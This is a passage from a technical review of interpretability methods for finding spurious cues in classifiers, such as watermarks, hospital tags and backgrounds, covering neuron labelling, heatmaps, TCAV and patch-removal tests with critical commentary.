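2. Have BLIP write a caption for each image, and have GPT-3.5 summarise what the captions share into five candidate labels.
3. Generate ten new images for each candidate with Stable Diffusion, show them to the network, and choose a label by how strongly its images activate the neuron and how closely they resemble the original ones.

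The third step is a small experiment with newly generated images. If a neuron's top photographs all show dogs on snow, the captions aren't enough to tell whether it responds to the dog or the snow. Testing the neuron on new images of each one separately can show which. However, the image generator may reproduce the same correlation by putting snow behind the dogs.

Crowd workers rated labels for neurons in a ResNet-50 from 1 to 5. Describe-and-Dissect averaged 4.15, compared with 3.67 for CLIP-Dissect and 3.14 for Network Dissection. The workers saw only each neuron's ten most activating images, so the ratings don't show whether a label fits weaker activations. In a smaller test, Describe-and-Dissect's third step improved the average rating only from 3.84 to 3.97.

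### "Fishing" neurons in a satellite classifier

Free descriptions can contain concepts that nobody would have put on a list, some of them odd. Bai and colleagues labelled the neurons of a ResNet-50 trained on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images showing ten types of land cover. In the last block of layers, 41.65% of the neurons had labels related to fishing and 29.74% had labels related to pink or purple. The researchers removed each group of neurons and measured accuracy again.

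| Neurons removed | Share of the layer | Average accuracy | Classes with 0% accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 95.26% | 0 of 10 |
| "Fishing" | 41.65% | 95.26% | 0 of 10 |
| "Pink" and "purple" | 29.74% | 24.33% | 6 of 10 |

Fishing is the stranger concept for a land-cover classifier, so a search of the labels for unexpected concepts would have ranked it first. Yet removing the neurons labelled "fishing" did not change the accuracy of any class. This may be because the images used for labelling came from ImageNet and Broden as well as EuroSAT. The label could be accurate because the neurons respond to photographs of fishing, but the neurons would still be irrelevant to the task if they are inactive on satellite images.

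Bai and colleagues' experiment does not establish their conclusion that pink and purple are spuriously correlated with the six classes whose accuracy fell to zero, among them forest and pasture. Losing 30% of a layer could disable several classes whatever the neurons represent. Their table does not include a comparison with removing an equal number of random neurons, although they made that comparison for another satellite network. Colour may also be a legitimate clue to land cover in a satellite image. Removing neurons tests only whether the network needs them, so changing the colours of the images would be a more direct test of whether it relies on colour.

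### Comparing what neurons do with what they should mean

An odd label is easier to assess when we know what the neuron should represent. An output neuron should represent the class it is named for. In *Finding Spurious Correlations with Function-Semantic Contrast Analysis*, Bykov, Kopf and Höhne (2023) looked for pairs of output neurons that behave alike even though their class names are largely unrelated in meaning. The neurons may behave alike because of something the two classes share in the training photographs.

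To measure how alike two neurons are, the researchers divided 50,000 images into ten blocks and took the image from each block that activated a neuron most. They then averaged both neurons' activations over these ten images, did the same with the other neuron's ten images, and compared the two pairs of averages:

functional distance = square root of [(1 − cosine of the angle between the pairs) / 2]

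Suppose the "diaper" neuron averages 6 on its own top images and the "rocking chair" neuron averages 3 on them. On the "rocking chair" neuron's top images, the "diaper" neuron averages 2 and the "rocking chair" neuron averages 6. The cosine of the angle between (6, 3) and (2, 6) is 0.71, so the distance between the neurons is 0.38. If each neuron averaged 0 on the other's images, the distance would be 0.71.

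The distance in meaning comes from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a tree from general to specific. Two classes are close if their paths through the tree separate late. Because the two distances have different scales, Bykov and colleagues converted each to its percentile among all pairs:

contrast = percentile of the distance in meaning − percentile of the functional distance

The researchers tested the method on watermarks, a known spurious feature of several ImageNet classes. GoogLeNet had 21 output neurons that separated watermarked images from others, and DenseNet-161 had 22. These neurons formed 210 and 231 pairs, out of 499,500 possible pairs in each network. The researchers kept the 2.5% of pairs with the most similar behaviour and ranked them by contrast. The first 10,000 pairs, 2% of the total, included 52 of GoogLeNet's watermark pairs and 42 of DenseNet's. A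 random selection of 10,000 would include about four or five. But 10,000 pairs is a lot to inspect, and the first 1,000 contained only eight watermark pairs for GoogLeNet and none for DenseNet.

In a separate search of DenseNet, they used a stricter limit on functional distance and examined 1,000 pairs by hand. In about a third, the two members resembled each other because the objects often appear together, in 12.3% because of a shared background, and in 2.6% because of an unnatural factor such as a watermark. Many others shared a real visual feature, such as the black-and-white pattern common to "snow leopard" and "crossword puzzle".

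The search also revealed cues the researchers had not known about. The classes "diaper" and "rocking chair" behaved alike because many training photographs of rocking chairs show small children, and ImageNet has no class for children. Pasting a child onto a picture of a chair shifted the prediction towards "rocking chair". The network also classified a photograph of a fisherman as a kind of fish, although there was no fish in it.

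Bykov and colleagues' method can detect a cue only if the cue affects at least two classes whose names are far apart in WordNet. It would miss a bird feeder that triggers only the "hummingbird" class. The method also requires knowing each neuron's intended meaning in advance, which rules out most hidden neurons.

*WASP* (2024) compares each class with concepts rather than with other classes. During training, the weights of a class's output neuron tend to drift away from the text representation of the class name and towards spurious attributes. *WASP* ranks the concepts that contribute to the neuron's activation and flags the highest-ranked ones that are not part of the class's meaning.

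### SemanticLens

Hidden neurons have no class name, so someone has to specify which concepts they may represent. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) have the user list valid and spurious concepts for each class. For "ox", the valid list included curved horns and a wide muzzle, and the spurious list included palm trees and watermarks.

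SemanticLens takes the images that most activate a neuron (30 were enough on ImageNet), crops them to the relevant part, and converts them to vectors with a version of CLIP. The average vector represents the neuron. Since CLIP also converts text to vectors, the program can compare the neuron with each list:

alignment = highest value, over the concepts in the list, of (similarity to the concept − similarity to an empty text)

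Each neuron therefore gets one score for valid concepts and one for spurious concepts. A third number estimates how much the neuron contributes to predictions of the class. Important neurons that match neither list are labelled "unexpected", and a person inspects them, which may reveal a cue that nobody suspected. In a ResNet-50, several unexpected neurons for "ox" responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which accompany oxen in the training images.

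The labelling has flaws even in this showcase. The paper labels neuron 179 of the same layer both as long-furred animals on grass and as Indian people, so either one label is a misprint or the neuron responds to both. In VGG-16, many neurons respond to several unrelated things and match neither list well, so the lists are less informative.

Dreyer and colleagues tested the ox cues on generated images without oxen. When an image contained only one cue (a palm tree, a cart or an Indian person), the logit for "ox" was almost always lower than for real oxen, with an AUC above 0.98. With all three cues, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's five most likely classes in more than half of the images. The cues add to the score, but Neuhaus and colleagues require a harmful spurious feature to trigger the class, and reaching the top five is a weaker result than that.

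They then examined 26 more classes and found spurious or background concepts among the important neurons of every one, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver". This finding depends on the labels, the estimates of importance and the lists of valid concepts. An incomplete list would make a class look worse than it is. It can also be hard to decide whether a concept is valid. Many shovels are made for snow, so one user might reasonably accept snow as a concept for "shovel" while another would reject it.

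### Concept circuits in vision transformers

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, September 2026) describes a method meant to work without anyone judging what belongs to a class. Chen, Li and Peng studied vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them together. They trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate part of the computation in every layer. As in a sparse autoencoder, only a few of its units are active at a time, and people can often recognise what a unit responds to. Each unit reads from one layer and writes to that layer and later ones, so the learned weights show directly how strongly one unit can influence another.

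These weights can be large between units that are almost never active together. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply them:

link strength = share of inputs on which both units are active × weight between them

The resulting links form the "global concept circuit". To look for spurious features, the method selects the unit with the most influence on a class's logit and examines every unit linked to it. It also counts how often each linked unit is active together with the chosen one on images of the class from three data sets. When the two are often active together, a strong link counts as "causal" and a weak one as "non-discriminative". If the link is strong but the units are seldom active together, the concept is classed as spurious, because the model relies on something that rarely accompanies the class.

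The paper presents two cases from a transformer trained on ImageNet. For "freight car" the rule picked out graffiti, and for "hummingbird" it picked out the bird feeder. As support, Chen and colleagues point out that Neuhaus and colleagues had found the same cues. Chen and colleagues don't report testing whether these predictions change when graffiti or feeders are removed from the images or from the network.

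A general test of the circuits replaced the activations of the ten most strongly linked units with their averages for each of 50 random ImageNet classes. Accuracy fell from 60% to 22% in CLIP and from 70% to 44% in the ImageNet transformer, while replacing random units had little effect or slightly raised accuracy. This shows that strong links matter to the predictions, but it doesn't show that the links the rule flags as spurious are in fact spurious.

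One reason for doubt is that link strength depends partly on how often the two units are active together, so a link can be both strong and rarely active only if its weight is very large. For example, a weight of 10 between units that are active together on 2% of inputs gives the same strength as a weight of 0.5 between units that are active together on 40%. But the researchers already distrusted large weights between units that are rarely active together. This problem is somewhat smaller because they measure the two frequencies on different collections of images.

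The rule also classifies features by how rare they are rather than by what they mean. A core feature that few photographs show, such as a hummingbird's tongue, could satisfy it. Water behind ducks could fail it and count as causal, since ducks are usually on water in any collection. The rule works best for cues like the feeder, which appears in a minority of the images. A person must still look at each unit's top images to find out what it represents, which Chen and colleagues list as a limitation of the method.

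A further experiment used transcoder units to correct a Waterbirds classifier built on CLIP. The researchers traced the units active on training images with water backgrounds and on those with land backgrounds, kept the units common to both, and replaced the rest with their averages. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%. Replacing the same number of random active units lowered accuracy on waterbirds on land to 22%, so the gain depended on which units were replaced. The procedure requires images sorted by background, so the cue must be known in advance. The paper gives no figure for landbirds on water, the other mismatched group.

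## Feature attribution and the unknown spurious cue

Feature attribution scores the parts of the input directly, so a heatmap can highlight a cue such as a hospital tag without anyone first finding the neurons that respond to it. How well this works depends largely on whether the user already suspects the cue.

### Four ways to compute a heatmap

The simplest method uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed very slightly. The gradient can miss a feature whose effect has already reached its limit. As an invented example, suppose a network's "waterbird" score depends on the amount of water in the picture as follows:

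score = water or 1, whichever is smaller

If the amount of water is 3, a slight change leaves the score at 1, so the gradient is zero. But removing all the water would lower the score to 0.

Integrated Gradients avoids this problem by starting from a baseline, often an all-black image, and gradually turning it into the real one:

attribution = (value in the image − value in the baseline) × average gradient along the way

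As the water increases from 0 to 3, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the way and 0 after that, so it averages 1/3. The attribution is 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is the water's full effect on the score.

SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many copies of the image, each with different random noise added. Guided Backpropagation backpropagates the gradient as usual but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU.

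### Wolves, horses and aeroplanes

The best-known early success involves a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) trained it on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the image.

Participants first saw ten of the classifier's predictions without explanations. It had misclassified two images, a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. Participants' trust dropped substantially once they saw which parts of the images had led to the predictions. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately included a husky on snow. Someone examining an unfamiliar network would have to find such revealing images without that help.

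Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a cue that nobody had planted. They studied a neural network and an older type of classifier based on Fisher vectors, both trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public set of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses well. The neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, but the older classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag.

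The researchers edited images to confirm that the older classifier relied on the tag. Cutting out the tag weakened the older classifier's "horse" prediction but barely affected the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse".

Looking through heatmaps one at a time is slow, and most of them may not show the cue. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts heatmaps into groups:

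1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Link similar heatmaps and find clusters with many links inside them and few between them.
4. Use the eigenvalues from the clustering to judge whether the clusters are well separated, and show the clusters to a person.

For the older classifier, the horse photographs formed four clusters. One showed horses with riders, one showed hurdles and other riding equipment, and two showed source tags, one in portrait photographs and the other in landscape photographs.

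SpRAy also showed that the neural network used a cue the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. The network needed square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs at the borders. In aeroplane photographs the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

SpRAy's discovery of the source tag is good evidence that attribution can expose an unknown cue. It succeeded because it examined every image of every class, so nobody had to guess which to look at. But a cue present in every image of a class would probably not form a separate cluster. The method also compares heatmaps position by position, which suits a tag in a fixed corner better than a bird feeder that can be anywhere in the image. Even the source tag formed two clusters, depending on the shape of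 the photograph.

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) added a score for how clearly the clusters separate, so that a person can start with the most suspicious classes. Pahde and colleagues describe another variant that clusters the relevance scores of neurons instead of pixels. This can separate cues that overlap in the image, such as a colour cast and a background texture. In every version, a person must judge whether an unusual cluster reflects a spurious cue or a legitimate one.

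Delzer and Bender (2026) tested SpRAy under harder conditions in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. Their data sets typically had only 800 training images, and as few as eight of these broke the link between cue and label in a given class. They report that SpRAy struggled with complex features and such severe imbalance.

### Networks with a planted cue

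The early successes don't show how often attribution fails, because a cue that nobody notices doesn't get published. Adebayo and colleagues measured this by training a ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network to rely on planted cues. The tasks were estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and naming dog breeds.

The three cues were a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. Each cue appeared with one class in the training data. In the bone-age task, for example, the researchers pasted the tag onto X-rays of prepubertal children.

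To verify that a network relied on a cue, they took images that did not contain it and that the network assigned to other classes. They then added the cue and counted how many predictions changed:

spurious score = share of these images that the network now assigns to the cue's class

A network counted as "spurious" if its score was above 0.85 for a cue, and as "normal" if its scores were below 0.1 for every cue and every class. The correct heatmap was therefore known in advance. For a spurious network and an image with a tag, it should highlight only the tag.

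They compared heatmaps using the structural similarity index, which measures how alike two images look. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate similarity, and above 0.75 high similarity. The table gives the results for the tag in the bone-age task.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
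| Known cue: spurious network on tagged images, compared with the expected heatmap | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Unknown cue: spurious and normal networks on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm: spurious and normal networks on tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm: normal network on tagged images, compared with the expected heatmap | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

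All four methods highlighted the tag reasonably well when the network relied on it (first row), but they also highlighted it when the network did not (last row). The two rows differ by only 0.09 for the gradient and by about 0.2 for Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. In the dog task, the gradient matched the expected heatmap slightly better for the normal network (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71). A bright tag in a heatmap is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on the tag.

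Guided Backpropagation had the highest value in every row, so it was the best method for highlighting the tag in a spurious network and the worst for false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier findings that heatmaps from this type of method do not depend on the weights in a network's later layers. Such a method might highlight any sharp lettering, whether or not the network uses it.

The second row simulates a search for an unknown cue, in which the user has only untagged images. High similarity means that the spurious network's heatmaps look normal, so the user would see no sign of a problem. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal the tag in this situation. The numbers are less clear, because similarity was weak (0.35 to 0.39), meaning the heatmaps did differ. But two networks trained separately may well produce different heatmaps even if neither relies on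 a cue. A user would also have no normal network for comparison, and an untagged image contains no tag for a heatmap to highlight.

Blur was much harder to detect, even for someone who knew about it. Similarity to the expected heatmap was between 0.13 and 0.35 across all methods and tasks. A heatmap can highlight a blurred background, but it doesn't show whether the blur or something else in the background matters.

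All these networks had ordinary training. Adebayo and colleagues cite research that found that input gradients may not indicate the features an ordinary network relies on, and that adversarially trained networks don't have this problem. Heatmaps of an adversarially trained network, such as the one behind Salient ImageNet, might therefore do better.

### When the cue is only in the training images

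*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) illustrates why the choice of image matters. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 to classify images, including some of sheep, and added a patch to some of the training photographs as a spurious cue. When they applied GradCAM to a misclassified test photograph, the heatmap could not show the patch because the photograph did not contain it.

An alternative method scores the pixels of training images by their influence on a test prediction. As the share of patched training images increased, accuracy on sheep fell and the method gave the patch more importance. Scoring training images partly addresses the problem of unknown cues, because those images must contain whatever cue the network learned from them.

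Adebayo and colleagues tested a simpler version of this idea, which ranks whole training images by their influence on a prediction. To confirm that a network relied on the tag, a user had to start from a tagged test image and notice that the most influential training images also had tags. The ranking could even be falsely reassuring. A common sign of a good explanation is a high share of top-ranked images from the test image's class, and this share rose when the network relied on a cue.

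### TCAV

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) asks how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user chooses. The concept's direction comes from a linear classifier trained on images with and without the concept, as in the work of Pahde and colleagues on medical artefacts. For each image of the class, TCAV then computes:

sensitivity = sum over neurons *j* of (gradient of the class's logit with respect to activation *j* × entry *j* of the direction)

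The sensitivity is positive if moving the activations slightly in that direction raises the logit. A probe alone cannot show whether the logit responds to the concept.

For an invented example with two neurons, suppose the direction for "tag" is (0.8, 0.6) and the gradient of the "pre-puberty" logit is (2, −1). The sensitivity is 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.0, so moving the activations slightly in the "tag" direction raises the "pre-puberty" logit. If the gradient were (−0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity would be zero, even though the activations encoded the tag.

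For the bone-age task, Adebayo and colleagues tested the three cues and six parts of the hand and wrist that a radiologist would examine. A radiologist labelled 325 images for each concept. The researchers trained each linear classifier 100 times, which reduced the risk of a chance result.

TCAV detected the spurious networks' reliance on the tag and the stripes but performed poorly on blur. It was also less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps, since it did not indicate that normal networks relied on the cues. However, the scores for the other concepts, six parts of the hand, did not differ significantly between spurious and normal networks, so they would not alert a user who hadn't thought to test for a tag.

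A method called ACE is meant to remove this dependence by cutting images into segments and using them as the concepts. Adebayo and colleagues found that the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples they tested and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

### A study with 200 people

Because similarity scores can't measure what people conclude from an explanation, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to assess dog-breed classifiers. They told only one of two groups about possible spurious cues. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

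| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Spurious network, not told | Spurious network, told |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among participants who did not know about the cues, no explanation led to a clear rejection of the spurious networks. Among those who knew, only TCAV brought the median rating below the midpoint of the scale.

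SmoothGrad and TCAV did apparently raise some doubt among uninformed participants, but not enough for them to reject the spurious networks. Those who saw either explanation gave the spurious networks a median rating of 3 and the normal ones a 4, whereas those without explanations gave both a 4. Influential training images lowered the rating of normal networks just as much, so that drop was not a sign of detection. Medians on a five-point scale are also coarse, and informed participants without explanations oddly rated spurious networks above normal ones.

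### Explainer Divergence Scores

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that an explanation can contain evidence of a spurious cue even when people cannot see that evidence. They replaced the human judge with a classifier that predicts whether an explanation came from a spurious network or a normal one. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from networks that were not used to train it. A score of 50% is no better than guessing.

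In theory, the loss of an ideal classifier gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations, which measures how much the sets differ. Their classifiers were rarely good enough for this estimate to hold, so they used accuracy instead.

Cardozo and colleagues' score can be compared across different types of explanation, whereas Adebayo and colleagues had used one measure for heatmaps and another for concepts. It was also unclear what a useless explanation would score on the older measures. When Cardozo and colleagues replaced heatmaps with pure noise, the older measure for known cues still gave 0.965, compared with 1.000 for ideal heatmaps, while the new score fell to 51%. Adebayo and colleagues had found that random images have a similarity close to zero, so the older measure evidently depends a lot on the images and how researchers process them.

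The main experiments used two synthetic datasets, dSprites and 3dshapes. The cues were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. For each cue, Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks. They used 70 of each to train the judging classifier and 30 of each to test it.

| Data set and cue | Integrated Gradients | Influential training images | Concept extraction |
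| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dSprites, square | 80% | 89% | 72% |
| dSprites, stripe | 83% | 88% | 71% |
| dSprites, noise | 72% | 80% | 74% |
| 3dshapes, square | 100% | 68% | 60% |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 100% | 87% | 72% |
| 3dshapes, noise | 99% | 70% | 57% |

Every type of explanation did better than chance. Heatmaps were the most informative type on 3dshapes, and influential training images were the most informative on dSprites. Concept extraction, which uses a network's activations to predict the concepts in an image, was usually the least informative. On 3dshapes, heatmaps revealed the spurious networks at least 98% of the time, even for images that did not contain the cue and belonged to other classes. People could see no obvious sign of a cue in these heatmaps.

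This result is compatible with the study of 200 people, because a classifier can learn patterns that a person would not notice. But it does not provide a way to detect unknown cues. The judging classifier learned from 70 networks that the researchers had deliberately trained to rely on the same cue it was later tested on, and anyone who could prepare such networks would already know the cue. The experiment also doesn't show whether a classifier trained on stripes would recognise a network that relies on a hospital tag. Cardozo and colleagues present their findings as a reason to look for ways to extract this hidden information.

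### Weight on a variable unrelated to the label

A heatmap can also mislead when it correctly shows what the network uses. Suppose a network detects a lung disease from two measurements, the brightness of the lung and of an empty corner of the X-ray. The disease makes the lung brighter by 1. A higher exposure makes the whole image brighter by 2 and is equally common among healthy and ill patients.

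| Patient | Exposure | Lung | Corner | Lung − corner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy | Low | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ill | Low | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Healthy | High | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Ill | High | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The corner says nothing about the disease on its own, since its average brightness is 1 in both groups. But the lung alone is not enough either, because a healthy lung at high exposure is brighter than an ill one at low exposure. The best possible cut-off on lung brightness classifies only three of the four patients correctly. Subtracting the corner removes the effect of the exposure and gives the right answer every time:

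score = 1 × lung − 1 × corner

Statisticians call the corner a suppressor variable. It has no relation to the label but improves the prediction by cancelling a disturbance in another variable.

The gradient gives the lung and the corner weights of equal size. For the ill patient with high exposure, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero attributes +3 to the lung and −2 to the corner. The corner doesn't predict the disease at all, but forcing the network to ignore it would lower its accuracy. A person who sees a bright corner in the heatmap might suspect a hospital tag and wrongly conclude that the network has learned a shortcut.

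Here the network uses the corner, and changing the corner's brightness would change the score. In the false alarms from the tag experiments, by contrast, the heatmap highlighted something the network did not rely on. An ablation would confirm that the network uses the corner, but it would not show that the corner is a spurious feature. That would also require checking whether the corner predicts the label in the data.

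The same problem affects concept directions. A linear classifier trained to recognise a tag from activations may give a large weight to a neuron that is unrelated to tags but cancels noise in another neuron. Delzer and Bender describe an alternative that computes each entry of the direction separately:

entry *j* = covariance between activation *j* and the cue's label / variance of the cue's label

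With the disease as the label, this formula gives 1 for the lung and 0 for the corner in the X-rays, instead of 1 and −1. Delzer and Bender report that such directions match the cue better when activations are noisy. They also warn that all the images should come from one class. Otherwise, core features that accompany the cue will covary with it too, and the direction will mix the two.

### Attribution through a chosen neuron

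Heatmaps show where the important part of an image is, but not what about it matters. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a large experiment on whether heatmaps help people understand a classifier. None of the attribution methods helped in one scenario, which involved understanding the classifier's failures. The proposed explanation is that people needed to know what mattered in the important regions as well as where those regions were. Consistent with this, heatmaps did not help when the important regions looked alike in different classes, no matter how accurately the heatmaps reflected the network.

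Concept relevance propagation tries to supply the missing information by computing a separate heatmap for a chosen neuron. It extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method that Lapuschkin and colleagues used for their heatmaps. LRP starts with the class's logit and passes it backwards through the network, dividing each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it:

relevance of neuron *i* = sum over neurons *j* in the next layer of (contribution of *i* to *j* / total contributions to *j*) × relevance of *j*

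Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the relevance of all the pixels adds up to the logit. Concept relevance propagation uses the same rule but lets relevance pass only through one or more neurons the user selects.

In the earlier example of a waterbird classifier, a water neuron added 3 to the logit and a neuron for webbed feet added 2. If the constant is zero, LRP distributes all 5 points over the image, and the heatmap is bright on both the lake and the feet. When the user selects the water neuron, LRP distributes only its 3 points, and the heatmap shows which parts of the image activated that neuron. Selecting a single neuron is especially useful when two features occupy the same place. Researchers can also use these heatmaps to measure how much of a neuron's response comes from outside the object.

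The method helps only partly with unknown cues. The user doesn't have to name a cue or collect examples of it, and can instead inspect the neurons most relevant to a class one by one. But the user must still work out what each neuron responds to, which is difficult to do from top-activating images. And if an image contains no water, the water neuron is inactive and receives no relevance, so the heatmap for that image doesn't show that the network relies on water.

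### Removing parts of the image

Another way to measure the importance of a region is to remove it and see how the prediction changes. In a convolutional network, this means covering the region with something, such as a grey square, and the network may react to the square itself. Vision transformers allow a cleaner test because they represent each patch of an image as a token and can process the image with some tokens missing.

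Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, used this property to search ImageNet. Their networks divide each image into 196 patches. They removed one patch at a time and recorded how much the probability of the correct class fell. They then compared the patches inside the bounding box, a rectangle that people had drawn around the object, with those outside it:

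maximum index = largest fall from a patch outside the box / largest fall from a patch inside the box

If removing a patch with a watermark lowers the probability by 0.10 and removing the most important patch of the object lowers it by 0.05, the index is 2. A value above 1 means the most influential patch is outside the box. A second index uses averages instead of maximums.

The researchers left out 11,221 of the roughly 50,000 validation images because the box covered almost the whole picture. They compared three networks with the same architecture, one trained with labels and two trained without labels, using methods called DINO and MAE. On images that all three classified correctly, the maximum index averaged 0.64 for the network trained with labels, 0.35 for the DINO network and 0.68 for the MAE network. How much a network relies on surroundings therefore depends on its training as well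 as its architecture.

The classes "space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball" had the highest values in all three networks. Salient ImageNet had also found problems with "space bar", and Neuhaus and colleagues had found problems with "puck". High values also drew attention to images in which watermarks influenced the prediction.

The method requires the object's location but no prior guess about the cue, so nobody had to suspect watermarks in advance. This is an advantage when searching for unknown cues. The method also works on individual images, provided they contain the cue.

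A cue outside the box is not necessarily spurious. Kang and colleagues looked through several hundred images with high values and found four common causes: wrong or incomplete boxes, a second object that often accompanies the first, tiny objects, and classes that look much alike. In one photograph of a rapeseed field, the box contained only a few plants, so the rest of the rapeseed counted as surroundings. The method also can't flag a spurious cue inside the box, such as a calibration patch that touches a skin lesion.

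Removing one patch at a time may also underestimate the effect of large backgrounds. A watermark can fit into a few patches, but a lake may fill fifty, and the network can still recognise the lake when one is missing. Because the calculation removes each patch while all the others are present, it misses effects that depend on removing several together.

In another experiment on mammograms, Kang and colleagues treated the breast as the relevant region. Some images had high scores because the networks gave importance to areas outside it, such as fatty tissue in the chest. Here the high scores led to specific regions that a radiologist could assess.

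### Testing a suspected cue on counterexamples

Some detection methods check predictions directly instead of relying on heatmaps. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for text classifiers, starting from a list of candidate cues, each paired with the label it seems to predict. To screen a cue, the method looks for training examples that contain it but have a different label. It then compares two rates:

- how often the classifier predicts the cue's label on these counterexamples
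- how often it predicts that label on examples without the cue

If the first rate is significantly higher, the cue passes the screening, and the method then generates altered texts for a causal test. For example, Mu and Andreas studied a classifier that associates "nobody" with contradiction. If a similar classifier predicts "contradiction" for 40% of the non-contradictory sentence pairs that contain "nobody" and for 10% of the pairs without it, the classifier probably relies on the word.

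The screening avoids one weakness of heatmaps, that they may highlight a word that has little effect on the prediction. However, it can't test a cue that has no counterexamples in the training data, such as a word that appears under only one label. A higher error rate could also arise because texts with the word are harder to classify for other reasons. The altered texts are meant to check for this by changing the cue itself. The screening also assesses only cues already on the candidate list, so whether it finds an unexpected one depends on how the candidates were generated.

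## Scoring where a neuron looks, then switching it off

Someone who knows where a cue appears in each image can measure how much of a neuron's heatmap falls on the cue. If some neurons respond almost only to the cue, switching them off should make the network rely on it less. Le and colleagues tested this and found that it helped only slightly, probably because many other neurons respond to both core and spurious features.

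### The neuron spurious score

Le and colleagues compute a "neuron spurious score" for each neuron in the penultimate layer:

1. Compute a GradCAM heatmap for the neuron on one image.
2. Keep only the parts of the heatmap above a threshold.
3. Calculate what share of this bright area lies inside a mask, which is an outline of the cue.
4. Repeat for other images (they used 50) and average the shares.

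score of neuron *i* = average over images of (bright area inside the mask / total bright area)

GradCAM usually explains a class prediction. *Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations* (2024) describes how it uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to find the image regions that matter to the prediction. Le and colleagues instead apply it to individual neurons. In a ResNet, each penultimate neuron is the average of one channel in that layer, so its heatmap is essentially that channel's activation map.

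In this invented example, a neuron in a skin-lesion classifier responds to four images with a calibration patch:

| Image | Bright cells | Bright cells on the patch | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 12 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 10 | 1 | 0.10 |

The neuron's score is the average, 0.5. This neuron switches between patch and lesion, but a neuron whose heatmap always covered both equally would get the same score.

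The score requires a mask of the cue, so it can only locate cues that are already known. *DiG-IN* (2023) uses a related score, the share of a neuron's heatmap that lies outside the class object. This score requires a mask of the object instead, so it could in principle flag a background cue that nobody had suspected. But *DiG-IN* reports it for only four core and four spurious neurons.

A neuron can respond to the cue and still get a low score. Le and colleagues show a heatmap that is bright around the edge of a patch. The bright area barely overlaps with the mask, so the score is low even though the neuron seems to respond to the patch's edge.

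### Removing the highest-scoring neurons

In a ResNet-18 trained on ISIC, the scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. Neurons above 0.7 consistently responded to the patch and those below 0.2 to the lesion. Neurons in between responded to one or the other, depending on the image.

Le and colleagues removed the neurons that scored above 0.7 by setting the weights connecting them to the classes to zero. In a second experiment, they also retrained the last layer on data in which all four groups were equally common.

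| Network | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 92% | 99% | 57% | 37% |
| High-scoring neurons removed | 90% | 100% | 59% | 40% |
| Last layer retrained | 81% | 99% | 75% | 51% |
| Neurons removed, last layer retrained | 81% | 99% | 77% | 56% |

Removing the neurons raised worst-group accuracy only from 37% to 40%, and the network may not have relied any less on the patch. The accuracy gap between malignant lesions with and without a patch fell only from 20 points to 19. Accuracy rose slightly on both malignant groups and fell slightly on unpatched benign lesions, as would happen if the network had just become a little more likely to predict "malignant".

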